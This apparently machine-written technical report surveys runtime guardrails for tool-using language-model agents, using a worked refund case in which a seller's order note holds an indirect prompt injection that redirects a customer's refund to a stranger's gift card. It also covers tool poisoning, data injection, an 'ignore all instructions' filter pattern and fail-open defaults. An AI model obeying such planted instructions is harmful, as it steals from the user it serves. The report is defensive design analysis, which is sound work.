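# Input, output, dialog and action rails in tool-using language model agents

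## How a tool-using agent works and the five kinds of rail

Rails, or guardrails, are checks that developers add to the program around a language model. They operate at run time, outside the model's weights, and can let something through, block it, or change it. Early rails served chatbots, where nearly everything worth checking was the text of the user's question or the model's answer. An agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that look up records, send messages or move money. An agent can give a customer a wrong answer, as a chatbot can, but it can also pay the customer's refund to somebody else. How well rails prevent such actions depends largely on where each rail sits in the agent's loop.

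### One turn of the agent loop

The model produces text, some of which is a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. A separate program, the harness, runs the loop, executes the tools and passes their results back to the model, so the model never accesses a database directly. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides this exchange into five steps, all of which occur in an ordinary refund.

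Ana writes to an online marketplace's support agent to ask for a refund on order 1001, for which she paid $80 by credit card. The agent has three tools: `get_order`, `issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination)` and `send_email`.

1. The harness sends the model Ana's message along with the definitions of the three tools. Each definition contains a name, a plain-language description and a JSON Schema, which is a standard way to declare which fields an argument object must have and of what types.
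2. The model returns a tool call: `get_order`, with 1001 as the order number.
3. The harness runs the lookup. The model cannot do this part, and OpenAI's instruction to developers is "you must execute it and return the result".
4. The harness sends a second request, which now also contains the call and the tool result: the price, the payment method, the delivery status and any notes on the order.
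5. The model either writes a reply to Ana or makes another call. Here it calls `issue_refund` with order 1001, amount 80 and Ana's credit card as the destination, and the harness goes back to step 3. The turn ends when the model returns a reply and no further call.

Only step 3 changes anything outside the conversation. Just before it, the harness has a complete, machine-readable description of what is about to happen and can still block it, so this is the natural place for a check. The check has to cover every tool call, because a single model response can contain several.

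The developer partly controls how much the model has to fill in. OpenAI advises against having the model supply arguments that the program already knows. The example in its guide is a refund function that takes no order number because the code passes it in. Ana's agent instead leaves all three arguments of `issue_refund` to the model.

### Prompt injection

The model receives the tool definitions, Ana's message and the contents of the order as text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting an instruction where the model will read it, and the model may follow it as though the developer or the user had written it.

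In a direct injection, the malicious text arrives in the user's own message. Debenedetti and colleagues describe it as user input that overrides the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), which makes the user the attacker. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term a little more widely to include attackers who get their text into an innocent user's message, for example if Ana pasted in a template from a website. In an indirect injection, the instruction sits in third-party data that the agent fetches, such as a web page, a document or a tool result, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. Kim and colleagues call this the most constrained of their threat models but still highly realistic.

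Ana's refund is vulnerable to an indirect injection. The marketplace lets sellers attach a note to an order, and `get_order` returns that note with the other order details. The seller of order 1001 has used the note to tell the support agent that refunds for this order must go to a particular gift card, which belongs to a stranger. If the model follows the note, it calls `issue_refund` with order 1001, amount 80 and the stranger's card, the harness pays, and the model tells Ana that her $80 refund has gone through. Ana's message is harmless and the reply she gets is literally true. The fraudulent call differs from the correct one only in the destination string.

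Two related attacks need separate names because a check that catches one can miss the others. Kim and colleagues list "malicious data injection", in which the attacker plants no instruction, only a value that the agent later uses. If the seller had put the gift card's number in a field labelled "refund account", the order would have contained no command for a detector to find. They also list tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's name or description, so that they reach the model in step 1, before any tool has run.

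The shop's written policy forbids what the seller is attempting. The policy is taken from the fictional retailer in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The agent must first establish who the customer is, must list the details of any consequential action and get an explicit yes, and may send a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In τ-bench, the tools' code enforces some of the policy. For example, a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile always produces an error. Other rules exist only as prose in the prompt, and the benchmark's airline policy tells the agent that the booking system will not check the conditions for a cancellation. Ana's marketplace has no check on who receives a refund. Its `issue_refund` tool pays any valid destination, so only the model or a rail can stop the theft.

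### Rails in the model and rails around it

Developers can try to train the model itself to resist the note. In *NeMo Guardrails*, the paper that introduced NVIDIA's open-source toolkit of that name, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) call the results of such training embedded rails. They contrast these with programmable rails, which a developer defines at run time and which do not depend on the particular model. In their survey, Kim and colleagues describe recent training methods aimed at injection. Some fine-tune a model to keep to its initial instructions when later text conflicts with them, and others teach it to rank the system prompt above user messages and external data. A model trained like this may well ignore the seller. But the marketplace cannot easily inspect or change what training put into the weights, and Kim and colleagues judge that current methods mostly address simple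 scenarios.

The prompt is a third place to put a rule, but a weak one on its own. Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from the prompt of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested. Its success on retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. They suspected that the model had been relying more on common sense than on the policy. On airline tasks, where the rules are more unusual, success fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, so the model depended more on the policy there. Those figures are from 2024, and newer models follow policies much better, but a sentence in the prompt still only makes a bad call less likely, while a few lines of code between steps 2 and 3 can make it impossible.

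This contrast is easy to exaggerate, since many programmable rails are themselves language models under another prompt. In the 2023 toolkit, the checks on harmful input and harmful output both prompted a model for a verdict. Rebedea and colleagues tested them on a balanced set of harmful and helpful prompts. With both checks on, GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts, against 93% with no rails, and wrongly blocked 2% of the helpful ones. The rails improved on training alone, and Rebedea and colleagues recommend using both. The test covered only text, with no tool calls, and even there the checks missed some harmful prompts and blocked some helpful ones.

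### The five kinds

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the current documentation of the same toolkit, divides rails by the stage where they act. The column most relevant to agents shows whether a tool call passes through each stage.

| Rail | What it intercepts | Does a tool call pass through it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input rail | The user's message, before the model reads it | No. The model has not made a call yet. |
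| Retrieval rail | Documents or passages from a knowledge base, before they enter the prompt | No. It handles text that may influence a later call. |
| Dialog rail | The course of the conversation: which step may follow which | In part. It can settle whether an action runs at this point. |
| Execution rail | A tool call before it runs, or its result afterwards | Yes, with the tool's name and its arguments. |
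| Output rail | The model's reply, before the user sees it | No. The calls that led to the reply have already run. |

The rails also differ in what they can do. According to NVIDIA's overview page for *NeMo Guardrails*, an input rail can reject a message and stop all further processing, or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. Dialog rails work on a short standard form of the message's meaning rather than its raw wording. The developer ties this form to permitted next steps in a rule language called Colang. Dialog rails determine, among other things, whether an action should run.

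*Guardrail Types* also lists which rails serve which purposes. It assigns protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, only to input rails. "Agentic security" is assigned only to execution rails, and it is the only purpose the page gives them apart from a catch-all row for custom rails. But NVIDIA also says that input and output rails are the most common. If that holds for agents too (the page gives no count), developers most often install rails that no tool call passes through.

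Another mismatch comes from the rails' origins in chatbots. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* describes a message passing through the five stages in order, from input through retrieval, dialog and execution to output. That is accurate enough for a single question and answer, but an agent repeats the middle stages several times before it reaches the end. Ana's refund involves one user message and one reply, but two tool calls and two tool results. The seller's note enters with the first tool result, long after the check on her message has finished.

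### The same check under several names

NVIDIA's documentation uses these five names fairly consistently, but they were not the original names, and other publishers use the same words for different things.

In 2023, Rebedea and colleagues divided rails into two categories. Topical rails steered the conversation and correspond to what are now dialog rails. Execution rails were custom actions, written in Python, that monitored the model's input and output. The toolkit's built-in execution rails checked facts, looked for made-up answers by comparing several samples from the model, and moderated messages in both directions. A filter on the user's message, now a standard example of an input rail, was therefore an execution rail. "Execution" then referred to the toolkit running the rail as code. In the present documentation, it refers to the tool call that the rail guards. The toolkit could already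 call outside services (one example in the paper sends mathematical questions to the WolframAlpha engine), but there was no category for checks on the arguments of such calls. An older documentation page, NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, already lists today's five kinds.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, sorts its checks differently. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes input, output and tool guardrails, with human approval as a separate mechanism that pauses the run until someone accepts or rejects the action. The SDK's reference pages divide tool guardrails into *input* tool guardrails, which run before a tool executes, and *output* tool guardrails, which run afterward.

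In their 2026 survey, Kim and colleagues reverse those two. They count checks on tool calls as output guardrails, because the agent produces the calls, and checks on tool results and stored memory as input guardrails.

| What is under check | Rebedea and colleagues | NVIDIA today | OpenAI | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Execution rail | Input rail | Input guardrail | Input guardrail |
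| Course of the conversation | Topical rail | Dialog rail | No separate kind | Output guardrail, for the order of actions |
| Tool call before it runs | No separate kind | Execution rail | Input tool guardrail | Output guardrail |
| Tool result | No separate kind | Execution rail | Output tool guardrail | Input guardrail |
| Final reply | Execution rail | Output rail | Output guardrail | Output guardrail |

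OpenAI's usage and the survey's are both reasonable, because a tool call is the model's output and the tool's input. But the ambiguity can mislead readers. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents and credited each with at least a partial output guardrail. A reader who learned the terms from NVIDIA would take that to mean a filter on replies, when it could equally be a check on shell commands. Knowing that an agent has output guardrails therefore doesn't tell you whether anything checks the model's calls to `issue_refund`. From here on, this report uses the terms as NVIDIA currently does, so a check on a tool call is an execution rail.

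Even when rails share a name, their position can matter. In the Agents SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Suppose Ana's marketplace has a reception agent that hands refunds to a specialist. For a refund, neither an input guardrail on the specialist nor an output guardrail on the receptionist would run. Tool guardrails run on whichever function tools the developer attached them to. OpenAI therefore gives this advice for such workflows: "Put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect."

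### Fail open and fail closed

A rail is software, often calling another model over a network, and it sometimes breaks. When that happens, a rail that fails open lets the message or tool call through, while one that fails closed blocks it.

OpenAI publishes a second library, called Guardrails, which wraps its ordinary client software in automatic checks. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* for that library, it fails open by default. If a check cannot run, for example because its configuration contains an invalid model name, the library treats the check as having found nothing wrong and the run continues. The *Quickstart* calls this "Fail-Safe" mode, an unfortunate name because the old computer security principle of fail-safe defaults means nearly the reverse, that access is refused unless something positively grants it. Developers have to switch on the strict alternative, "Fail-Secure" mode,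 which raises an error when a check cannot run.

Failing open is probably fine for a rail that checks the tone of replies, but it is harder to defend for one that guards `issue_refund`. If a misspelt setting disables the check on refund destinations, the default lets the stranger get paid without raising an alarm. Failing closed, however, delays every honest refund while the check is down, and anyone who can crash the check can hold up Ana's money. OpenAI advises developers of agents that do authorized cybersecurity work to fail closed if the review of an action times out or becomes unavailable.

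When a check finds a violation, rather than breaking, the Guardrails library by default rejects the offending tool call or tool result and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. A developer can have it halt the whole run instead.

### What the benchmarks test

Much of the evidence on rails for agents comes from two lines of benchmark, and each of them covers about half of Ana's case.

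AgentDojo tests injection through tool results. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals for them. A user task might be to pay a bill stored in a file, and an attacker goal might be to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment yields 629 security cases. In each case, the attacker's text sits in data that the agent will encounter during the user's task. Ordinary code then inspects the state of the environment to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model for this check because an injection that fools the agent might fool that model too.

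AgentDojo reports three numbers. Benign utility, which later sections call benign success, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Benign utility and the attack success rate have to be read together, because an agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. In 2024 the attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and adding an attack detector reduced that to 8%. Those scores are now dated, and they came largely from generic attacks. AgentDojo warns that a defence against any one fixed attack is easy to build, and the framework is meant to take on new attacks written against particular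 defences.

*StepGuard* (2026), a paper on training models to act as guards, still uses the benchmark. It places the guard just before tool execution, which makes the guard an execution rail. The paper also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in settings such as shopping and GitHub. Some third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful and the agent should follow them, so a defence cannot score well by ignoring every instruction it finds in data.

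The τ-bench family tests customer service under a written policy, and its original version has no attacker. Yao and colleagues gave the agent tools, a database and a policy document, and had a second language model play the customer. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each designed so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one correct outcome. Scoring compares the final database with that outcome and checks that the replies contained the required information. Another measure, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, which matters more than single-attempt success for a shop that handles thousands of refunds. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts was below 25%.

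The later *τ²-Bench* (2025) added a telecom domain in which both the customer and the agent can use tools. Sierra, the company behind the series, released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026, adding voice calls and large collections of company documents and correcting errors in the older tasks. In the newest version, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent builds the customer-service agent from a business's records, which is then tested on simulated customers. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of those simulations, against 82.2% for a reference solution by human experts. Having a model build a refund agent and its rails is therefore not yet a reliable way to get one that follows the rules.

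The original τ-bench scores an agent by the final state of the database. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that issues the right return without first asking the customer for confirmation can still get full marks. This matters for rails because the agent has broken the policy in a way that the database doesn't record.

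## Input rails: checking the user's message

An input rail checks the user's message, ideally before the model has made any tool call, so it affects tool use only indirectly. Rejecting Ana's refund request keeps the model from calling any tool, but if the rail lets the request through, the model can call any of the three tools with any arguments.

### How the rail reaches a verdict

The simplest method is pattern matching. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* describes a filter in which an administrator lists words and phrases and chooses whether to block requests that contain them or replace the matched text with asterisks. One sample entry blocks "ignore all instructions", regardless of capitalization. Such a filter is fast and predictable, but easy to get around. If it matches the phrase literally, it misses "ignore all previous instructions".

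A developer can also have a language model check the message. The jailbreak check that Rebedea and colleagues published in 2023 put the user's message into a short prompt that asked whether it would "make a language model break moderation policies" and told the model to answer yes or no. In the toolkit, as NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* shows, a flow of a few lines runs the check and, if the message is not allowed, has the bot refuse and then stops. The developer can change what the rail catches just by editing the prompt. But every message requires an extra model call, and the attacker's text becomes part of the judging model's prompt.

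Another option is a trained classifier, a model used only to sort messages. Optimizely's *Input guardrails overview* describes one for Opal, the company's AI assistant. Administrators write rules in plain language, and Opal trains a classifier to enforce them.

For Uber's customer-facing agents, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, compared four methods:

- **Similarity search** converts the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and compares it with stored examples of allowed and forbidden requests. It was the fastest method, but it coped poorly with new kinds of request, and somebody had to maintain the examples for every agent.
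- **A fine-tuned classifier** did well on agents from its training data and worse on new agents, or when an agent's duties changed.
- **A prompted language model** received a written description of what the agent may do and classified the message directly.
- **A hybrid** used similarity search for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It was accurate, but the engineers would have had two systems to run.

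They chose the prompted model, mainly because one model could then serve many agents, each with its own written description.

### Rejecting, masking and rephrasing

An input rail in NVIDIA's toolkit can reject the user's message, mask parts of it, or rephrase it. To mask or rephrase the message, the rail overwrites the variable that holds it.

Masking is the only case where an input rail affects a tool's arguments, and it can break the tool call. Suppose Ana includes her email address and the rail replaces it with a placeholder. If the model calls `send_email`, it has only the placeholder to put in the address field. Cloudera offers a setting that gives the model the masked value and the tool the original, for instance so that the tool can look up a customer by email address. This keeps Ana's address from the model and lets the tool work, but it does not check whether the email should go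 to her address.

### Blocking and parallel checks

Waiting for a check delays every reply, so developers may prefer to run it alongside the model, which is the default in OpenAI's Agents SDK. *Guardrails*, a page of the SDK's JavaScript documentation, describes two modes, which developers select with the `runInParallel` option. In blocking mode, the guardrail finishes before the SDK calls the model, so a rejected request uses no model time and runs no tools. In parallel mode, the guardrail and the agent start at the same time, so if the guardrail triggers late, the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools".

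How much this matters depends on the tool. Suppose the guardrail takes two seconds to reject a dishonest customer's message. If the model only calls `get_order` in that time, the result is a needless lookup. But if the message already contains an order number, an amount and a destination, the model may call `issue_refund` straight away, and the money may be gone before the guardrail rejects the message. The SDK then throws an error and halts the run, but this doesn't reverse the refund.

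NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*, a repost of release notes for the Python SDK, lists a fix that narrows the gap for streamed runs. The fix stops tool execution once the SDK knows that an input guardrail has triggered, but it cannot help if the tool has already finished.

OpenAI recommends blocking mode when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel mode when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. An agent that can issue refunds seems a clear case for blocking mode, at least if nothing else checks them.

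Rails that alter the message must run before the model call, because a model running in parallel has already received the original text. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library accounts for this with three stages, including a "preflight" stage that runs before the model call and an "input" stage that runs in parallel with it. OpenAI gives masking and moderation as examples of preflight checks, and jailbreak detection as an example of an input check. A developer who puts a check in the "input" stage because it examines the user's input will therefore have it run in parallel with the model. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that if input rails running in parallel with one another alter the message, the result may depend on their order and timing.

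OpenAI's Guardrails library raises an exception and blocks execution when a check finds a violation in a message, unless the developer suppresses the exception. If the check itself breaks down, the library fails open by default, letting the message through. One wrong setting that breaks an input rail can therefore let every message through unchecked.

A check can also run without error and do the opposite of what its author intended, as in the sample code on OpenAI's JavaScript page. The guardrail there is meant to keep math homework away from a customer support agent, but the code compares the answer with "false" instead of "true", so it would let the homework through and block Ana's message. The equivalent sample in OpenAI's main developer guide has the correct condition.

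### Why only the first agent's guardrails run

The Agents SDK skips an input guardrail on the refund specialist because, according to OpenAI, these guardrails are meant for user input. User input enters the workflow at the first agent, which here is the receptionist.

This makes it a little odd that developers attach input guardrails to individual agents and not to the run as a whole. OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the Python documentation, explains that guardrails tend to be closely tied to a particular agent and different agents need different ones, so keeping each guardrail with its agent makes the code easier to read. That is a sensible reason for arranging code this way, but it is unrelated to security. A developer could easily assume that a guardrail on the refund specialist protects refunds, although it provides no protection in this workflow.

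By contrast, Optimizely's Opal evaluates every input that the chosen agent receives, whether or not a general guardrail is active for the whole installation, according to *Assign an input guardrail to a specialized agent*. The specialist's check would therefore run on whatever the receptionist passed along, but it would cover only that incoming text, not the refund call that the specialist makes afterwards.

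### From harmful prompts to out-of-scope requests

Early tests of input rails measured whether they stopped harmful prompts. A 2023 test by Rebedea and colleagues used only 200 prompts, half of them harmful, so the improvement from adding input and output rails together to GPT-3.5 Turbo amounts to about six prompts.

The results for an older model, text-davinci-003, show the input rail's own effect more clearly. The model blocked 24% of harmful prompts unaided and 87% with only the input rail, which also blocked 3% of helpful prompts. Adding the output rail raised these figures to 97% and 5%. An input rail seems to help most when the model itself refuses few harmful prompts. Both models are now obsolete, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

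A customer service agent also needs protection from harmless requests that fall outside its job. Pal and colleagues designed their rail, which Uber has in production, to address this problem. For each agent, they divide possible user messages into those that fit the agent's function and those that the rail should reject. Nobody can list every message in either set, so the rail uses written descriptions of permitted and forbidden requests. A language model drafts the first allowlist by reading the agent's code, prompts and tools. The rail then runs in "shadow mode", classifying real traffic without blocking anything, while the team adds legitimate requests that the draft missed. A person must approve each new version before it takes effect.

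To test the idea, Pal and colleagues wrote a benchmark called PAGE, which borrows AgentDojo's four settings but runs none of its tools or injection attacks. Its messages are legitimate, adversarial or out of scope. Many of the harder out-of-scope messages are ordinary requests addressed to the wrong agent, such as a hotel booking sent to the bank. The same classifier received different instructions in each run:

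| Instructions to the classifier | Adversarial messages blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, revised once | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist did badly on out-of-scope messages because a list of known attacks gives the classifier no basis for rejecting a polite request for a hotel. Adding the blocklist to a good allowlist cut the share of bad messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but it raised the number of legitimate messages blocked from 36 to 82 per thousand. These results are more mixed than Pal and colleagues' conclusion that the blocklist adds nothing useful. Most shops would probably not accept the extra blocked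 messages for ordinary questions, though some might for an agent that moves large sums.

Two features of the test weaken these results somewhat. The 2,000 messages behind the table mix users' messages with agents' replies, so the percentages do not describe the input rail alone. The labels also follow the same allowlist that the classifier receives, so the test measures how faithfully the classifier applies the list. A classifier given a list that wrongly left out refunds could still score well. Overfitting is a smaller worry. The team revised the allowlist after studying the classifier's mistakes on the benchmark, but when they repeated the exercise on separate portions of the data, the classifier still reached about 96% accuracy on messages that were not used for the revision.

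Pal and colleagues report that in production the rail wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows under 2% of those it should stop. They don't break these rates down by agent. They also report that 2.1% of production prompts exceed the classifier's length limit and that the system rejects these without classifying them. If the agent then refuses these messages and many of them are legitimate, the figure of under 1% cannot include all of those wrongful blocks.

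The classifier allows or blocks each message as a whole, so it can block a legitimate request because of another request in the same message. It blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a legitimate request with an adversarial or out-of-scope one. If Ana had added an unrelated question about her tax return, the classifier might well have blocked her refund request too.

Uber's input rail has to finish before the agent starts, rather than running in parallel with it, so the engineers wanted a model that would respond in under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. They chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token. In their comparison of candidates, it took a median of 95 milliseconds and approved 99–100% of legitimate requests. It also approved 15% of a set of generic adversarial requests, compared with 7% for a model in the same family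 that took 150 milliseconds.

The classifier runs faster because it answers with a single token and because about 93% of its input is the same from one request to the next, so the server can reuse earlier work. In a load test of the finished system, the median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds, excluding network and application overhead.

Pal and colleagues also set other language models to attack the rail over several turns. Knowing the exact wording of the allowlist helped the attackers most. Even then, the rail blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable model, and over 90% in the other scenarios. These figures probably overstate how well the rail works, because the attacking models often refused to take part, with refusal rates on the first turn ranging from 17% to 71%.

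Banking is the closest of the four settings to Ana's refund. It is also where the revised allowlist had its lowest detection rate for adversarial messages (93.4%) and its highest rate of wrongful blocks (6.4%). The paper does not explain this, but a likely reason is that honest and dishonest payment requests can have the same wording. "Send my refund to this gift card" is acceptable if the card is already in the customer's profile and forbidden if it isn't. The classifier has only the sentence and the allowlist, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

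Ana's own message would rightly pass any of these checks. Pal and colleagues exclude indirect injection from the attacks they defend against. Their rails do not inspect the tool calls that the agent makes between the user's message and its final reply, though they plan to add such a check. In the version they tested, the seller's note would bypass the input rail.

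## Retrieval rails and checks on tool results

In the toolkit that Rebedea and colleagues introduced, a retrieval rail runs after the search of the knowledge base. It can reject a retrieved passage, so that the model never receives it, or alter the passage, for instance by masking sensitive data. NVIDIA's sample configuration includes a retrieval rail named `check retrieval sensitive data`.

Suppose the marketplace keeps its help articles in a knowledge base, and the agent looks up the returns policy before answering Ana. A retrieval rail could discard an article that somebody had tampered with, or remove an employee's phone number from an article. The risk is fairly small because the marketplace's own staff wrote most of the articles.

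A tool result poses the same problem because it also brings outside text into the prompt, but the text can come from many more places. Kim and colleagues rank agents by the external data they use, from none, to sources fixed in advance, to arbitrary sources. They add that third parties may also have written the tools. Even `get_order`, which reads from a database the shop runs, can return outside text, because an order record combines values from the shop's software, such as the price, with whatever the seller typed into the note.

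NVIDIA classifies a check on a tool result as an execution rail, so a developer who has installed only retrieval rails may have no check on what `get_order` returns. The help articles could also go unchecked if the developer later turns the search into a tool that the model calls.

### Unchecked results in NVIDIA's default engine

NVIDIA's toolkit has two engines that run the rails. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* covers the default engine, LLMRails, and warns that messages carrying tool results do not pass through its input rails. It adds that tool results "are trusted by default".

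The page demonstrates the risk with a lookup tool rigged to return "BOMB ME" instead of a client's ID. The system prompt tells the model to use the client's ID in every answer. When a user asks for NVIDIA's stock price on behalf of a client called John Smith, a model with no rails typically repeats the string next to the price. Adding an input rail makes no difference, because it checks only the user's harmless question. When NVIDIA adds an output rail as well, the user gets "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that."

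NVIDIA strongly recommends output rails for this reason, but they work better for the demonstration than for Ana's refund. In the demonstration, the harm comes from "BOMB ME" appearing in the reply, and the sample output rail looks for abusive, explicit or otherwise offensive language. A reply telling Ana that her $80 refund has gone through contains nothing offensive, and the harness has already paid the stranger by the time the rail checks it. The refusal in the demonstration also withholds the correct stock price.

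Developers can add their own checks on tool results. NVIDIA's release notes for version 0.17.0, the first with tool calling, list optional "tool input rails" that validate and process tool messages. The name is easy to misread because OpenAI uses *input* for tool guardrails that check the tool call and *output* for those that check the result.

### Checking the structure of a result

The newer engine, IORails, has built-in checks that can validate both the model's tool calls and the tool results that the application sends back. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list the engine as an opt-in feature of version 0.21.0, and NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes it as experimental.

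The application resends the whole conversation with each request, including earlier tool calls and their results. Every call has an identifier. If the model's call to `get_order` has the identifier `call_1`, the rail blocks the next request unless the result meets four conditions:

1. It carries an identifier that belongs to an earlier call, here `call_1`.
2. No other result in the same turn uses that identifier, so each call has exactly one result.
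3. It names the same tool as the call, `get_order`.
4. Its content is a string or a list of content blocks.

These conditions catch mistakes in the harness. For example, if the harness ran two lookups at once and attached both results to `call_1`, the rail would block the request. The check also takes little compute because it runs locally without calling another model.

The seller's note passes all four conditions because it is part of a genuine result from a genuine call. NVIDIA acknowledges that the rail does not check the content for safety. The rail also does not yet enforce a response schema, which would declare the fields a result should contain. A schema could reject a record with an unexpected field, but the seller's note would still pass because orders are supposed to include one.

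The rail also does not prove where a result came from. The application supplies both the call and the result, so a match shows only that the request is internally consistent. Someone who could alter the conversation before it reaches the engine could invent both a call and a matching result.

IORails fails closed when it receives a malformed tool result or cannot parse one. But if a rail name is misspelt in the configuration, NVIDIA's software reverts to the default engine and runs none of the IORails tool checks, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Developers can set `require_iorails=True` to raise an error instead.

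### Removing text from a result

A rail can also alter a tool result, much as a retrieval rail alters a passage. Quarkiverse's *Tool Guardrails*, the documentation for a Java framework, describes guardrails that modify a result after the tool has run. The model receives only the modified version, and several guardrails can modify the result in sequence.

Ana's marketplace could use such a guardrail to delete the seller's note from every order. This would stop any attack through the note, however the seller worded it, and would require no judgement about what the note means. But the agent may sometimes need the note, for example if the seller recorded a promised partial refund in it. The marketplace would then need a way to tell harmful notes from useful ones.

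### MAS-Guard

A content check searches a tool result for instructions aimed at the model. In Ana's refund, it is the first check that could detect what the seller has written. Like input rails, content checks can use a trained classifier or a prompted language model.

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, describe a system of the prompted kind, which covers single agents and groups of cooperating agents. Its local layer, A-Guard, connects to an agent's harness and intercepts user messages, tool registrations (when a tool is made available to the agent), tool calls, tool results and the agent's replies. A fixed rule selects the checks for each event by its type, so no model call is needed to decide which checks to run. In Ana's case, this works as follows:

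- **Ana's message** goes to a check for direct injection, which can block it.
- **The call to `get_order`** needs no check if the developer has explicitly marked the tool as read-only.
- **The order record** goes to a check for injected instructions, which can block it before the agent reads it.
- **The call to `issue_refund`** goes to a check on whether the action serves what the user asked for. If this check objects, MAS-Guard pauses the call until the user approves it.

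Tool registrations and replies have no check in the current version, so A-Guard would miss malicious instructions in a tool's description.

Gemma-4-26B-A4B-IT, an open-weight model separate from the one running the agent, checks recent tool results, with the user's latest message as context. It is prompted to judge whether the returned text functions as a live instruction to the assistant, for instance by overriding the assistant's existing instructions or diverting it into an unauthorized task. It should pass quoted text, ordinary source material, receipts for completed actions and any doubtful cases.

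A note that tells the support agent to send refunds to a gift card would probably fail this check. A malicious data injection that only puts the card's number in the order might well get through. The later check on `issue_refund` would be unlikely to help, because Kachuee and colleagues designed it to judge whether an action fits the user's intent, and Ana did ask for a refund. They exclude whether the arguments are correct and whether the destination is authorized.

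MAS-Guard's second layer governs communication between agents. Developers write each agent a "charter" that sets out its role, the message formats it accepts and the content it must not send or receive. Some of these rules run as ordinary code, and others need a language model to interpret the messages.

Kachuee and colleagues tested the whole system on six benchmarks, four with several agents and two with one:

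| Agent model | Attack success rate without MAS-Guard | Attack success rate with MAS-Guard | Benign success without MAS-Guard | Benign success with MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

The attack success rate fell sharply, with little loss of success on benign tasks. With GPT-5.6-Terra, A-Guard alone reduced the attack success rate to 7.8%, so the local checks account for most of the improvement on that model.

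However, the average depends heavily on one benchmark, OverThink, which supplies about a third of the attack cases. It plants pointless reasoning exercises in retrieved documents to make the model waste computation. MAS-Guard cut OverThink's success rate with GPT-5.6-Terra from 34.5% to zero, which accounts for a little over half of the overall reduction for that model. Since these attacks arrive only through retrieved documents, this is good evidence that the check on tool results works on conspicuous injections. But an unrelated puzzle is much easier to spot than a note about refunds in an order that Ana wants refunded. Simply marking the text as untrusted and telling the model to treat it as data reduced the OverThink rate to 0.7%.

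On Agent Security Bench, which mixes injections through tools with attacks on the user's message and the agent's memory, MAS-Guard reduced the rate from 44.6% to 13.2% with the same model. Its designers had each benchmark's documentation and some development samples when they wrote the charters, so a team writing charters for attacks it hasn't seen might do worse.

MAS-Guard can also fail open. If a developer sets a time limit and the checks exceed it, the current version cancels them and lets the event through. Most of the experiments used a 45-second limit.

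Kachuee and colleagues report no results on AgentDojo, because they used some of its data to tune their prompts. They have not published the exact prompts either, so it is hard for others to test the system on AgentDojo.

### Detection rates and false alarms

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 small detectors on tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench. Without using a language model, Liu ran the tool calls that solve each task, once in a clean environment and once with attacks planted in the data. Results from the clean run were harmless by construction, and any result that differed in the second run contained an injection.

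τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu added them. He put malicious instructions in product names because sellers write those names on a marketplace, which makes the test unusually close to Ana's case.

In the table, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless results that a detector flags at its default setting. To compare detection rates fairly, Liu adjusted each detector until it flagged 1% of harmless results and then measured how many injections it caught.

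| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
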